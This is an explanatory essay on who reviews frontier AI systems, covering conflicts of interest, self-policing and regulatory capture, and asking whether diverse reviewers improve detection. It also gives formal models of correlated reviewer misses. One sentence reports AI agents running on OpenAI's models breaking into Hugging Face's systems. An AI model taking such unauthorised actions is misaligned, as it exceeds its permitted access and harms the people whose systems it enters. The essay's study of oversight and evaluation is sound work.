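# Diverse Expertise in AI Oversight and the Problem of Self-Policing

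## Who reviews AI systems, and the two ways review can fail

The companies that develop advanced AI systems also do most of the safety checks on them. One proposed remedy is a wider mix of reviewers: doctors, lawyers and social scientists alongside the engineers, people from more countries and backgrounds, and organisations outside the company. Would that make up for AI companies largely checking themselves?

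Oversight means examining an AI system or its developer for safety problems, with some way for the findings to change what the developer does. A reviewer is anyone who does this, whether an employee, an adviser, an outside tester, an auditor or an official. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that frontier companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. They attribute this control to the companies holding most of the data, logs and model access that an evaluation needs. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation and so have some stake in the conclusion, but the companies describe their own testing in much the same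 way.

### Who reviews a frontier model today

The developer's own safety staff do most of the work of reviewing AI systems. In a technical report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, describes two rounds of risk assessment by internal teams. The first covers what the model can do and the second covers the safeguards. Outsiders may complement either round. The company hires and pays these internal teams, often partly in shares, and its executives can overrule them. In the opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them.

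A company's board of directors can in principle overrule its executives. Shareholders or a controlling foundation usually appoint the directors, and the company usually pays them. OpenAI also answers to a Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), the nonprofit research lab Transluce published terms that let it take disputes over access or redactions to this committee and give the committee the full findings. Outside advisers have a weaker position because management typically picks them and may ignore their recommendations.

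Companies also hire testers on contract. Some do red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. The company chooses these testers, pays them, sets the scope of the work and decides whether to hire them again. It may also control what they publish. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) describes a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent.

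Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its systems or examine its practices. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has lobbied for outside verification of AI, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there are only a few dozen in the world. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit that hires its own staff and chooses its own methods. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it model access and free usage.

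The company still decides whether to invite such an evaluator and how long the visit lasts. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. NPR found that SecureBio got four, although under a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. In a few cases, METR has assessed models with no company involvement. These came from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. Evaluators can't do this with unreleased models. When METR prepared its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to host embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access closer to that of its staff. This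 is in line with a pledge on outside evaluation in the voluntary White House Accord.

Government institutes are the only reviewers that the company neither picks nor pays. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its purpose is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI as of May 2026. These agreements are voluntary, as Hatheway points out, and the developer still decides whether to release a system. Some legislators want to change this, and Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028.

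Of these reviewers, only the board has formal authority over the executives who decide on a release, and it depends on others to tell it what is wrong.

### Detection, reporting and action

For a safety finding to do any good, someone has to detect the failure and report it to the people who need to know, and the developer then has to act on it.

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that gives health advice. In long conversations, the chatbot sometimes calculates a child's dose of a common painkiller as if the child were an adult. The testers are all software engineers. They check several hundred medical facts but never think to ask about a child, so nobody notices the problem.

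Suppose the team hires a children's nurse, who finds the error on her second day. Her contract is up for renewal next month and nobody wants to delay the launch, so she files the error under minor inaccuracies and the managers never hear of it. Or suppose she is braver and writes a blunt report. The launch committee reads it, adds a line to the small print about consulting a doctor, and releases the chatbot on schedule. Hiring the nurse allowed the team to find the error, but in both cases the child still gets the wrong dose.

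Expertise mainly affects whether people detect a failure, because they are unlikely to recognise one they don't understand. Incentives mainly affect whether someone who already knows about a failure reports it or spends money on fixing it. This distinction is a way of sorting the evidence rather than a finding, and the two categories overlap.

Incentives also affect whether reviewers detect problems, because they shape the terms on which reviewers work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, any of which can make an evaluation less rigorous however expert the evaluator is. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have not included access to the developer's live internal systems,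 which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether internal safeguards work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the field as concentrating on what models can do and, increasingly, how they tend to behave, with comparatively little attention to companies' risk governance or safety culture. A specialist in organisational failure can't use her expertise to detect problems if she is assigned to test a model's knowledge of chemistry.

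Expertise can also help at the later steps. The nurse can explain how much harm a wrong dose does, and her report is harder to dismiss than an engineer's.

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies act on evaluators' findings. They reviewed 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86 per cent), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate company response that credited the finding.

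A company that quietly fixed a problem would be counted among the 154, so the figure does not measure how often companies did nothing. It does show that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company acted. Every one of these findings was already in a published report, so the trouble in these cases was not a failure to notice problems.

### Conflict of interest, self-policing and capture

A conflict of interest is a tie, such as fees, shares, access or the prospect of a job, that gives a reviewer a reason to be lenient. A reviewer who has one may still judge fairly. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, also has a business deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. METR has no fee to lose but has disclosed softer ties, which NPR lists: its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay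 on good terms with AI companies, it works from a research centre that also hosts some of their staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees.

Ties like these are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. If he is right, the reviewers best able to detect a failure will often have the most reason to be lenient about it, and a company or regulator that excludes everyone with such ties will lose some of its most capable reviewers.

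Self-policing means that the company under review chooses the reviewers, the questions, or what happens to the findings, so a review can be self-policing even if every reviewer is an outsider. Self-policing also comes in degrees. A company may pick the evaluator but let it publish freely, or accept an evaluator it did not pick but censor the report.

Regulatory capture is what happens when a body with a public duty to oversee an industry comes to serve the industry instead. The overseer starts out independent, at least on paper, but loses that independence later, perhaps because it recruits from the industry or relies on it for information. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent verification organisations, the licensed private bodies that several American states want to use to check AI systems, could be captured if legislators mandate them without sound institutional design. Hatheway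 already sees industry influence at CAISI, partly because the agency describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. That description is weak evidence on its own, because any agency that needs companies' consent to test their systems also needs regular contact with them.

A reviewer with a financial tie to a company can be too lenient without being dishonest. She acts in bad faith if she knows that a finding is serious and hides it or plays it down for her own benefit. In unconscious leniency, she sincerely believes that an ambiguous result is harmless, but would have judged it more harshly if her income did not depend on the company. The threat of punishment may deter a reviewer who knows she is hiding something, but it is unlikely to do much about one who thinks she has been fair. For unconscious leniency, it seems more promising to remove the financial tie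 or have someone without one review the same result.

Some pressure on reviewers fits neither description. In July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated together. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also disclosed, Reuters reported, that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

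### Three kinds of diversity

Calls for more diverse review can refer to at least three kinds of diversity. Disciplinary diversity means that reviewers trained in different fields, such as security, medicine, law and sociology. Demographic diversity means that they differ in gender, age, ethnicity, language or country. Institutional diversity means that they work for organizations with different sources of income.

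A review can draw on diverse expertise without being independent. A company could recruit a biologist, a lawyer and a sociologist from three continents and put all of them on its payroll. When OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors in November 2026, it promised to work towards an assessment ecosystem with "diverse expertise and approaches", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That promise concerns skills and methods, and OpenAI could keep it while choosing every assessor itself.

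Evaluators and at least one developer treat expertise and independence separately. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluation organisations, has one condition on independence from the companies and another on differing viewpoints and areas of expertise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as two requirements. The reporting template in *Audit Cards* (2025) has one heading for who the auditors are, including their expertise, and another for integrity, which covers their selection, conflicts of interest and pay.

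Institutional diversity is the easiest of the three to overestimate, because counting organisations is a poor way to measure it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, found the same names recurring on boards and elsewhere among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. One METR board member, for example, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. He argues that many, though not all, of the twelve belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. His post is a polemic on a personal blog, but Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, also reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to the movement.

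This criticism raises two separate worries. Evaluators with ties to AI companies have a reason to be lenient. Those with ties to each other may share a view of which risks matter and so all overlook the same failures, even if they are willing to criticise the companies. This second problem is one of detection, and a grant from a foundation with no stake in any AI company could cause it as easily as a fee from an AI company could.

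Evidence that one kind of diversity improves review does not show that another kind does. If an experiment found that testers who together speak ten languages find more harmful outputs than testers who all speak one, it would support using demographically diverse testers to detect problems, but it would not show that adding a lawyer helps or that testers on a company's payroll would report what they found.

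The opening question is therefore two questions. The first is whether a diverse group of reviewers finds failures that a uniform group would miss. The second is whether diversity weakens the effect of bad incentives, so that a failure someone has found is more likely to reach the people who need to know and to change what the developer does.

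## The arguments for and against widening the range of reviewers

There are four main arguments for widening the range of people who review AI systems. People from other fields may notice harms that engineers miss. A wider group may define failure differently and look for problems that a narrow group would ignore. People exposed to a risk arguably deserve a say in whether to accept it. People whose careers lie outside the AI industry may have less to lose by objecting. Each argument could be right even if the others are wrong, and they face different objections.

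### Harms that engineers miss

An AI system can hurt people even when it works as its engineers intended, because of how people use it or where an organisation deploys it. Other professions have long studied such harms, and engineers often have little training in them. A review group that includes those professions should therefore find failures that engineers alone would miss.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, bases this argument on system safety, a discipline that studies how machines, operators and organisations together cause accidents. He distinguishes safety from reliability. A part is reliable if it consistently does its job, but safety also depends on everything around the part. An accurate facial recognition system can be reliable and still help someone persecute a minority. Weather models are sometimes wrong, but pilots can use them safely because they also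 have live measurements and train for sudden changes. A reviewer who checked only accuracy might approve the facial recognition system and reject the weather model.

Dobbe was responding to the first *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. He objects that it defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs and concentrates on technical fixes. The experts included a panel nominated by 30 countries and several international bodies, so if Dobbe is right, recruiting from many countries did not prevent a narrow focus. He also thinks it is not enough to add social scientists who work separately, because engineers and social scientists each tend to study their own half of a system and neglect how the halves interact. He sees the same split in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose drafters gave technical and non-technical questions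 to different working groups.

Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger take their examples from older technologies in *A shrinking path to safety*, the Edinburgh Futures Institute's response to the British government's plans for its 2023 AI safety summit. They write that engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and that women die in cars at much higher rates as a result. They also point to pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen and routinely failed to detect dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the Covid pandemic.

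These cases show that narrow testing can kill people, but they are weaker evidence that a mixed panel would have prevented the harm. Vallor and Luger chose the cases because something went wrong, and do not compare them with devices that mixed teams designed. An engineer who tested the oximeter on a more varied set of patients could have found the fault without a sociologist's help. A better test would give the same AI system to a team of engineers and a mixed team of the same size, with equal time and access, and count the serious failures each finds. It should also record any failures the mixed team misses because it has fewer engineers.

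*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) makes a narrower case than its title suggests. It starts from the idea of teaching human values to an AI system by asking people many questions and training a model on the answers. The result can only be as good as the answers, and people have biases, gaps in their knowledge and a limited ability to reason. Finding out how much this matters requires experiments on people, which most machine learning researchers do not have the background to design.

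Their main example is debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that telling the truth is the best strategy. AI systems in 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play all three parts. If practised liars regularly beat honest debaters, the method would have a serious flaw that better machine learning would not fix. This is a reason to have social scientists run experiments rather than sit on review panels, but it shows how a safety method could fail for reasons outside most engineers' training.

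One objection is that outsiders may lack the technical skill to judge what they see. Irving and Askell ran into this problem in an informal trial, where two debaters, one of them lying, argued about a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson. She believed the liar because she had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't realise this and never corrected her. In a second debate they let a judge ask questions throughout, which they say fixed the problem. Two informal debates don't prove much, but they suggest that lay reviewers should be able to question the engineers rather than just read a finished report.

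Advocates can also reply that they want other experts to work alongside the engineers, not replace them, and Vallor and Luger accept that governments need a great deal of technical expertise. That reply is less convincing when time is short. If evaluators get four days with a model, an hour a sociologist spends on it may be an hour a security specialist loses. Being distinguished in another field doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Irving and Askell mention evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

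### Deciding what counts as a failure

Before reviewers can look for failures, someone has to decide what counts as a failure, and that decision involves values as well as facts. A manager may think an AI tool that monitors how fast warehouse staff work is working perfectly, while the staff think the tool itself is the problem. In *What Do We Want From AI?*, John Nelson (2026) argues that what benefits one group often harms another, as with managers and workers, and that people can therefore agree about AI ethics only on the tamest terms. If he is right, whoever writes the reviewers' instructions determines much of what the review can find.

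The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made an influential version of this argument in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (*Science*, 2023). In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes it as a case against a narrow technical approach and for a "sociotechnical" one, which treats AI as part of a larger system of people and institutions. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), Lazar and Nelson also want safety work to consider the values of diverse stakeholders, because the technical agenda alone cannot answer questions about companies' accountability.

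People who work on AI safety disagree about what the term covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the simple view that any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as safety research. This view conflicts with how safety researchers tend to describe their goal, which is in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. A hiring tool that discriminates against older applicants would be a safety failure on the simple view, but perhaps not for someone who worries mainly about catastrophe. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes another meaning in American debates about China, where limiting the supply of advanced chips counts as a safety measure.

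In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue against tying AI safety closely to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. They say this may exclude researchers who approach safety in other ways, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt predictions of such a disaster to resist safety measures. To show that the field is broader, they reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found through searches that ended in November 2023. They sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system performs badly because its data are faulty or unusual.

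The breadth comes partly from their method. They searched for papers on "robust" as well as "safe" AI, and they left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, a limitation they acknowledge. Their results also show that a field can cover many risks without drawing on many disciplines, since the largest groups of work were new algorithms and simulations. They studied researchers rather than reviewers, so their case for inclusion applies to oversight only if review panels have similar blind spots.

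The argument would be stronger if different groups defined failure differently and if those definitions changed what reviewers found. There is some evidence for the first condition. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe a Google DeepMind project that held focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos in the United States. The resulting rules for AI behaviour differed in important ways from rules that developers had written. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules and propose new ones. Their list differed from Anthropic's, but when the researchers trained a model on each list, the two models performed equally well and the one trained on the public's list was only slightly less biased. Both projects concerned how to train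 a model, so it remains open whether a different list of failures would change the results of a safety review.

Panels that have to agree on what failure means may be slow, and if a dangerous system gets through, every member can blame the others. Participants at the Stanford workshop that Valenzuela and Harding describe worried that long discussions could delay justice. A sensible reply is to separate the jobs. A broad group could settle the list of failures well before a launch, a smaller technical team could test for them, and one named executive could sign off on the release. But this works less well for new kinds of systems, because nobody knows in advance which failures to list.

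Some people in AI safety worry instead that a broader agenda will push out the gravest risks. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the community has long feared this, but suggests that everyday concerns about jobs or surveillance could bring more people to care about existential risk. That may be true of a political movement, but a review team with a fixed number of days still has to choose what to test.

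### Longino's conditions for useful criticism

The philosopher of science Helen Longino offers a theory of why a mixed group might notice more and define problems better. People find it hard to see their own background assumptions. An engineer who takes it for granted that every user reads English fluently will not write this down as an assumption, because she does not realise it is one. *Rigor in AI* (2025) describes the same difficulty in AI research, where researchers can treat contested value judgements as neutral.

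Longino's solution is to look for objectivity in communities rather than in individuals. As Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* explains, she thinks that people with different assumptions are better placed to recognise and correct each other's. But she does not think that variety is enough. She sets four conditions:

- **Venues:** there are established places to criticise methods, evidence and assumptions.
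- **Uptake:** the community responds to criticism and changes its views when the criticism is good.
- **Shared standards:** critics and the people they criticise can appeal to the same public standards.
- **Equality of authority:** qualified members have equal intellectual authority, so that nobody can dismiss an argument because of who made it.

Hiring a varied panel meets none of these conditions by itself. The panel needs a meeting before the launch where it can object, written criteria for what counts as serious, and managers who change the product when the objection is sound. A sociologist on the panel also needs some assurance that the engineers won't ignore her because she can't code.

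Equality of authority is the hardest condition to apply, because it covers only qualified people and someone has to decide who they are. *Inclusion and Objectivity* (Levisohn, 2001) opens with Thabo Mbeki, the South African president whose public doubts about the cause of AIDS drew attention to a few researchers who rejected the role of HIV. Few people would want a health authority to give those researchers an equal voice. But if an AI company decides who is qualified, it can exclude its best critics by calling them unqualified. Longino also had scientific communities in mind, where critics can keep arguing for years. A review panel inside a company has a launch deadline and reports to management, so her account gives a reason to expect diversity to help but isn't evidence that it does.

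### A say for people exposed to the risk

The argument from legitimacy starts from the premise that people who bear a risk should have some say in accepting it, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent despite knowing far more about the operation. Its other premises are that the risks of AI fall on much of society and that a few companies and governments currently make the decisions. AISIG's newsletter post *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political* makes this argument using the "all-affected principle" of the democratic theorist Robert Dahl. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that safety requires continuing citizen participation, and proposes channels for dissent before, during and after the choice of which values a system should serve.

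This argument applies even if the public finds no failures that the engineers missed, because patients' representatives, for example, might still reasonably refuse a risk that the company was happy to take. Researchers could observe whether affected people reject risks that companies accept, and whether the companies then give way, but no experiment can prove that those people have a right to refuse.

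Valenzuela and Harding also describe an argument that leaving people out actively harms them. It begins with a result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about a person who cares about several independent things, but whose AI system pursues only some of them. Under mild assumptions, if the system optimises for long enough, the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad for that person, because the system sacrifices the things it isn't pursuing to get more of the things it is. Hadfield-Menell then supposes that each thing matters to a different person. The same mathematics implies that anyone whose concern the system ignores will eventually end up worse off, not just miss out on the benefits. Some of the workshop's audience noted that this may not hold in real systems, where the things people care about are often connected. The result also concerns what a system optimises, so it supports widening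 panels only if panels can change that.

It is also unclear whom to invite. Current users are an obvious choice, but a technology can also affect communities that do not yet have access to it. Marie-Therese Png, who argued at the workshop for including people in the Global South, acknowledged that it is hard to know which stakeholders to engage in countries with little power.

Companies can also consult people without giving them any influence. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They distinguish three forms of participation. Participation as work means that people label data or correct a system's mistakes, often without pay or without knowing it. Participation as consultation means short projects in which designers ask people for their views and then leave. Participation as justice means long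 partnerships in which the people affected share in the design. Sloane and colleagues write that when cities began to require public workshops before approving building projects, the workshops could become performances whose organisers ignored what the public said.

An AI company could hold a few focus groups, publicise them and release the system unchanged. This could be worse than no consultation if it persuades outsiders that someone has checked the company's work.

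Consultation can be useful without giving more power to the people consulted. *Power to the People?* (2022) recounts how large American corporations adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. Asking users produced better products but was very unlikely to empower them. Dobbe gives a more recent example from the European bodies that write technical standards for AI. Citing the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, he says attempts to broaden participation have not stopped companies from writing the rules for their own products.

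Sloane and colleagues still support participation. They recommend asking for consent, paying people for their work, designing each consultation for its setting and building long-term relationships, although they doubt that participation as justice is possible inside a profit-driven company. Others have proposed scales that make empty consultation easier to recognise, though these cannot make a company give people power. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) relates Sloane's categories to Sherry Arnstein's "ladder", which ranks forms of citizen participation by how much power they give citizens. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes "Democracy Levels", milestones for judging how democratic a decision about AI is.

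### Less to lose by objecting

The argument from independence is that people from other fields often have somewhere else to work if an AI company drops them, so they should find it easier to object. Irving and Askell, Dobbe, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh instead base their cases on what people from other fields know or care about.

The premise about careers has some support. According to a talk by Shazeda Ahmed that Valenzuela and Harding summarise, much AI safety research comes from staff at AI companies or at nonprofits with funding from the effective altruist community. A safety specialist who falls out with both kinds of employer may struggle to find similar work, while a children's nurse can go back to her hospital.

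But the nurse loses this advantage if she leaves the hospital for a permanent job at the AI company. A philosopher or doctor on the payroll has the same conflict of interest as an engineer. In a post on OpenAI's website that shares its title with their paper, *AI safety needs social scientists*, Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists to run the proposed experiments. This brought in another discipline, but the same company still paid the salaries. Part-time advisers, such as the members of OpenAI's well-being council, may keep their main jobs elsewhere, but they can still value the fees, access or prestige.

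A reviewer from another field could even be more dependent on the company. A machine learning engineer who resigns in protest can probably get an offer from a rival company, but a philosopher may not find a university that will match her salary, so she may have more to lose by objecting.

The best reply is to recruit reviewers who keep secure jobs outside the industry and whose careers the company cannot affect. That would help, but their protection would then come from job security rather than from their different training. An engineer with a permanent post at a university or a government institute would have much the same protection.

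Researchers could test this by showing the same evidence of a failure to four groups: engineers and doctors who work for the company, and engineers and doctors who do not. If both groups of outsiders rated the failure as more serious than the employees did, the likely reason would be their independence. If doctors rated it as more serious than engineers did, whether or not they worked for the company, the likely reason would be their profession. Only the second result would suggest that hiring from other disciplines makes reviewers less lenient even when the company pays them, but that result could also mean that doctors understand the harm better.

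### Which arguments concern incentives

The argument from missed harms is about detection. The argument about defining failure is mostly about detection too, but a definition can also affect reporting, because reviewers have little reason to report something that isn't officially a failure. The argument from legitimacy is about who has the right to decide, and acting on it changes what a developer does only if the people consulted have real power. Only the argument from independence directly claims that diversity cures self-policing, and it depends on who controls reviewers' livelihoods rather than on what they know.

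## What formal models say about diverse and dependent reviewers

Probability theory offers a simple argument for adding reviewers. Suppose each of n reviewers has the same chance p of catching a given failure, and whether one of them misses it has no bearing on whether the others do. The failure escapes only if all n miss it, so the team catches it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If reviewers missed failures independently of one another, those who each catch only 30 per cent of failures would catch 83 per cent as a team of five and 97 per cent as a team of ten. A company could then make up for mediocre reviewers by hiring more of them, whatever their backgrounds.

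The assumption that reviewers miss things independently is the weak point. People with the same training tend to overlook the same things, and even strangers struggle with the same hard cases. Engineers worked out the consequences in the 1980s while studying how to keep software errors from bringing down aircraft.

### Failures that everyone finds hard

One proposed defence against software faults was to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and take the majority output, in the hope that the versions would rarely fail at the same time. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the versions will tend to fail together even if the teams never speak to each other.

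Imagine everyone who could have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those people whose version would get it wrong, so that a high θ means a hard input. Now choose two programmers at random. On any particular input, the two versions go wrong independently, and both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the figure that matters is the average over all inputs:

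P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence would predict. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies across inputs and can't be negative. Two versions will therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally hard. If the first version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the second is more likely to fail too.

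*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) illustrates this with a made-up case of five inputs and four possible programs. A program chosen at random fails 580 times in 100,000. Two programs chosen this way both fail 370 times in 100,000, over 100 times as often as the roughly three times expected if their failures were independent. The second program still helps, but far less than it would if failures were independent.

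Eckhardt and Lee also estimated how many programs would have to vote by majority to fail less than once in a billion runs, if the programs fail on average twice in 10,000. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently, but their model gave 17. They had to invent the pattern of difficulty behind that number because nobody had measured one. John Knight and Nancy Leveson soon confirmed in an experiment that separately written programs do tend to fail together.

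The same mathematics applies to people who look for faults. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular failure, and average over failures instead of inputs. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses this version to show that a second round of the same method finds less than it would if the rounds were independent. Independence fails when some failures are harder to find than others, whatever the average difficulty. Even excellent reviewers would therefore have correlated misses if they shared a blind spot, and poor reviewers would miss things independently if they found every failure equally hard.

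### Reviewers with different strengths

Eckhardt and Lee draw all their programmers from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow for different pools, such as teams who have to use different programming languages or testing methods. Each pool then has its own pattern of difficulty. For one reviewer from pool A and one from pool B,

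P(both miss) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the two pools tend to find the same failures hard. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if the failures that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The pair then does better than independence predicts.

Suppose an AI system has two failures, a dosing error and a security hole. A nurse has a 10 per cent chance of missing the dosing error and a 90 per cent chance of missing the security hole, and for a security engineer the chances are the other way round. Each of them misses half the failures on average, so independence predicts that a pair will miss 25 per cent. Two nurses will actually miss 41 per cent, but a nurse and an engineer will miss only 9 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

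Littlewood, Popov and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in data on railway signalling. In their study, 63 computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated programs, 27 by reading the code (checkers) and 36 by testing what it did (testers). In the second program, 94 per cent of the testers missed one fault that only 15 per cent of the checkers missed, while 81 per cent of the checkers missed another that only 28 per cent of the testers missed. The researchers calculated that two checkers would miss 25.3 per cent of the faults and two testers 32.9 per cent. One of each would miss 17.9 per cent, less than the 21.7 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

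In the first program, the mixed pair did slightly worse than independence predicts, leaving 19.9 per cent instead of 19.4, but still beat two checkers, who would leave 23.5 per cent. The researchers calculated all these figures from individuals' performance, so the figures leave out any effects of people with different training working together. They also concern differences in method, and a team of checkers from ten countries might still share the same blind spots.

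Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is best to use every available method and spread the effort as evenly as possible, but only if the methods meet a strict condition. They must be interchangeable in any mix, so that two rounds of A and one of B, for example, are as good as two of B and one of A. Without that condition, mixing methods can be the worse choice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out that a second method can be very different from the first and still so much worse that two rounds of the first would be better. Their point formalizes the worry that a sociologist might take up time that a security specialist could have used. They also see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system without measuring it. The covariance also has to be measured when AI models review other AI models.

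Attempts to improve reviewers can also make them more alike. Popov and Littlewood examine this trade-off for programs in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. Debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. A standard training course for AI evaluators could have a similar effect if it teaches everyone to look for the same things.

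### Can a diverse group beat the best individuals?

The most famous formal argument for diversity comes from Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 capable job applicants and can hire either the 20 with the best scores or 20 at random. They give conditions under which the random group does better, and summarise the result as "diversity trumps ability".

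In their model, problem solvers search a set of possible solutions for the single best one. Each starts somewhere, moves to better solutions when she can find them, and eventually gets stuck. In the simplest version, the next person then starts from where the last one stopped. The group as a whole gets stuck only at a solution that none of its members can improve on. The theorem has three main conditions:

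- **Difficulty:** nobody can find the best solution from every starting point.
- **Diversity:** for every solution except the best, at least one person in the pool would not get stuck there.
- **Uniqueness:** one type of problem solver is better on average than all the others.

The proof compares two large groups. The first is drawn at random, and if it is big enough, it will almost certainly include someone who can get past each sticking point, so it will find the best solution. The second consists of the top performers from a much larger crowd. If that crowd is large enough, they will all be copies of the single best type. They all get stuck in the same places, so together they do no better than one of them alone, which by the first condition sometimes fails to find the best solution.

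Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which each of 2,000 points on a circle had a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher looked for high values by trying three fixed step sizes. On average, groups of the ten best searchers reached 92.6 and groups of ten random searchers reached 94.5. With groups of 20, the gap shrank to about one point, because the 20 best searchers were less alike than the ten best.

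In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argues that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have the same value, because someone who leaves one sticking point may then gain nothing. Once that is repaired, she says, the theorem only restates its assumptions that everyone together always succeeds and that the best problem solver alone sometimes doesn't. It also relies on clones, and so compares groups that no employer chooses between. With six types of problem solver, her version of the proof compares 50 random draws from the six with the best 50 of 10,000 draws, who are all copies of the same one.

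She also reran the simulation and reproduced its result, but she attributes it to randomness. Her evidence is that groups she built to have the highest possible diversity scores did worse than the median random group. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the diversity score compares step sizes position by position. A searcher who tries steps of 5, 6 and 9 counts as completely different from one who tries 9, 5 and 6, so a group can get a high score without being very diverse in any useful sense.

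Others have defended the result. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, although he thinks her point about randomness is valuable. Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, maintains that diversity does explain the simulation results, but concludes that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

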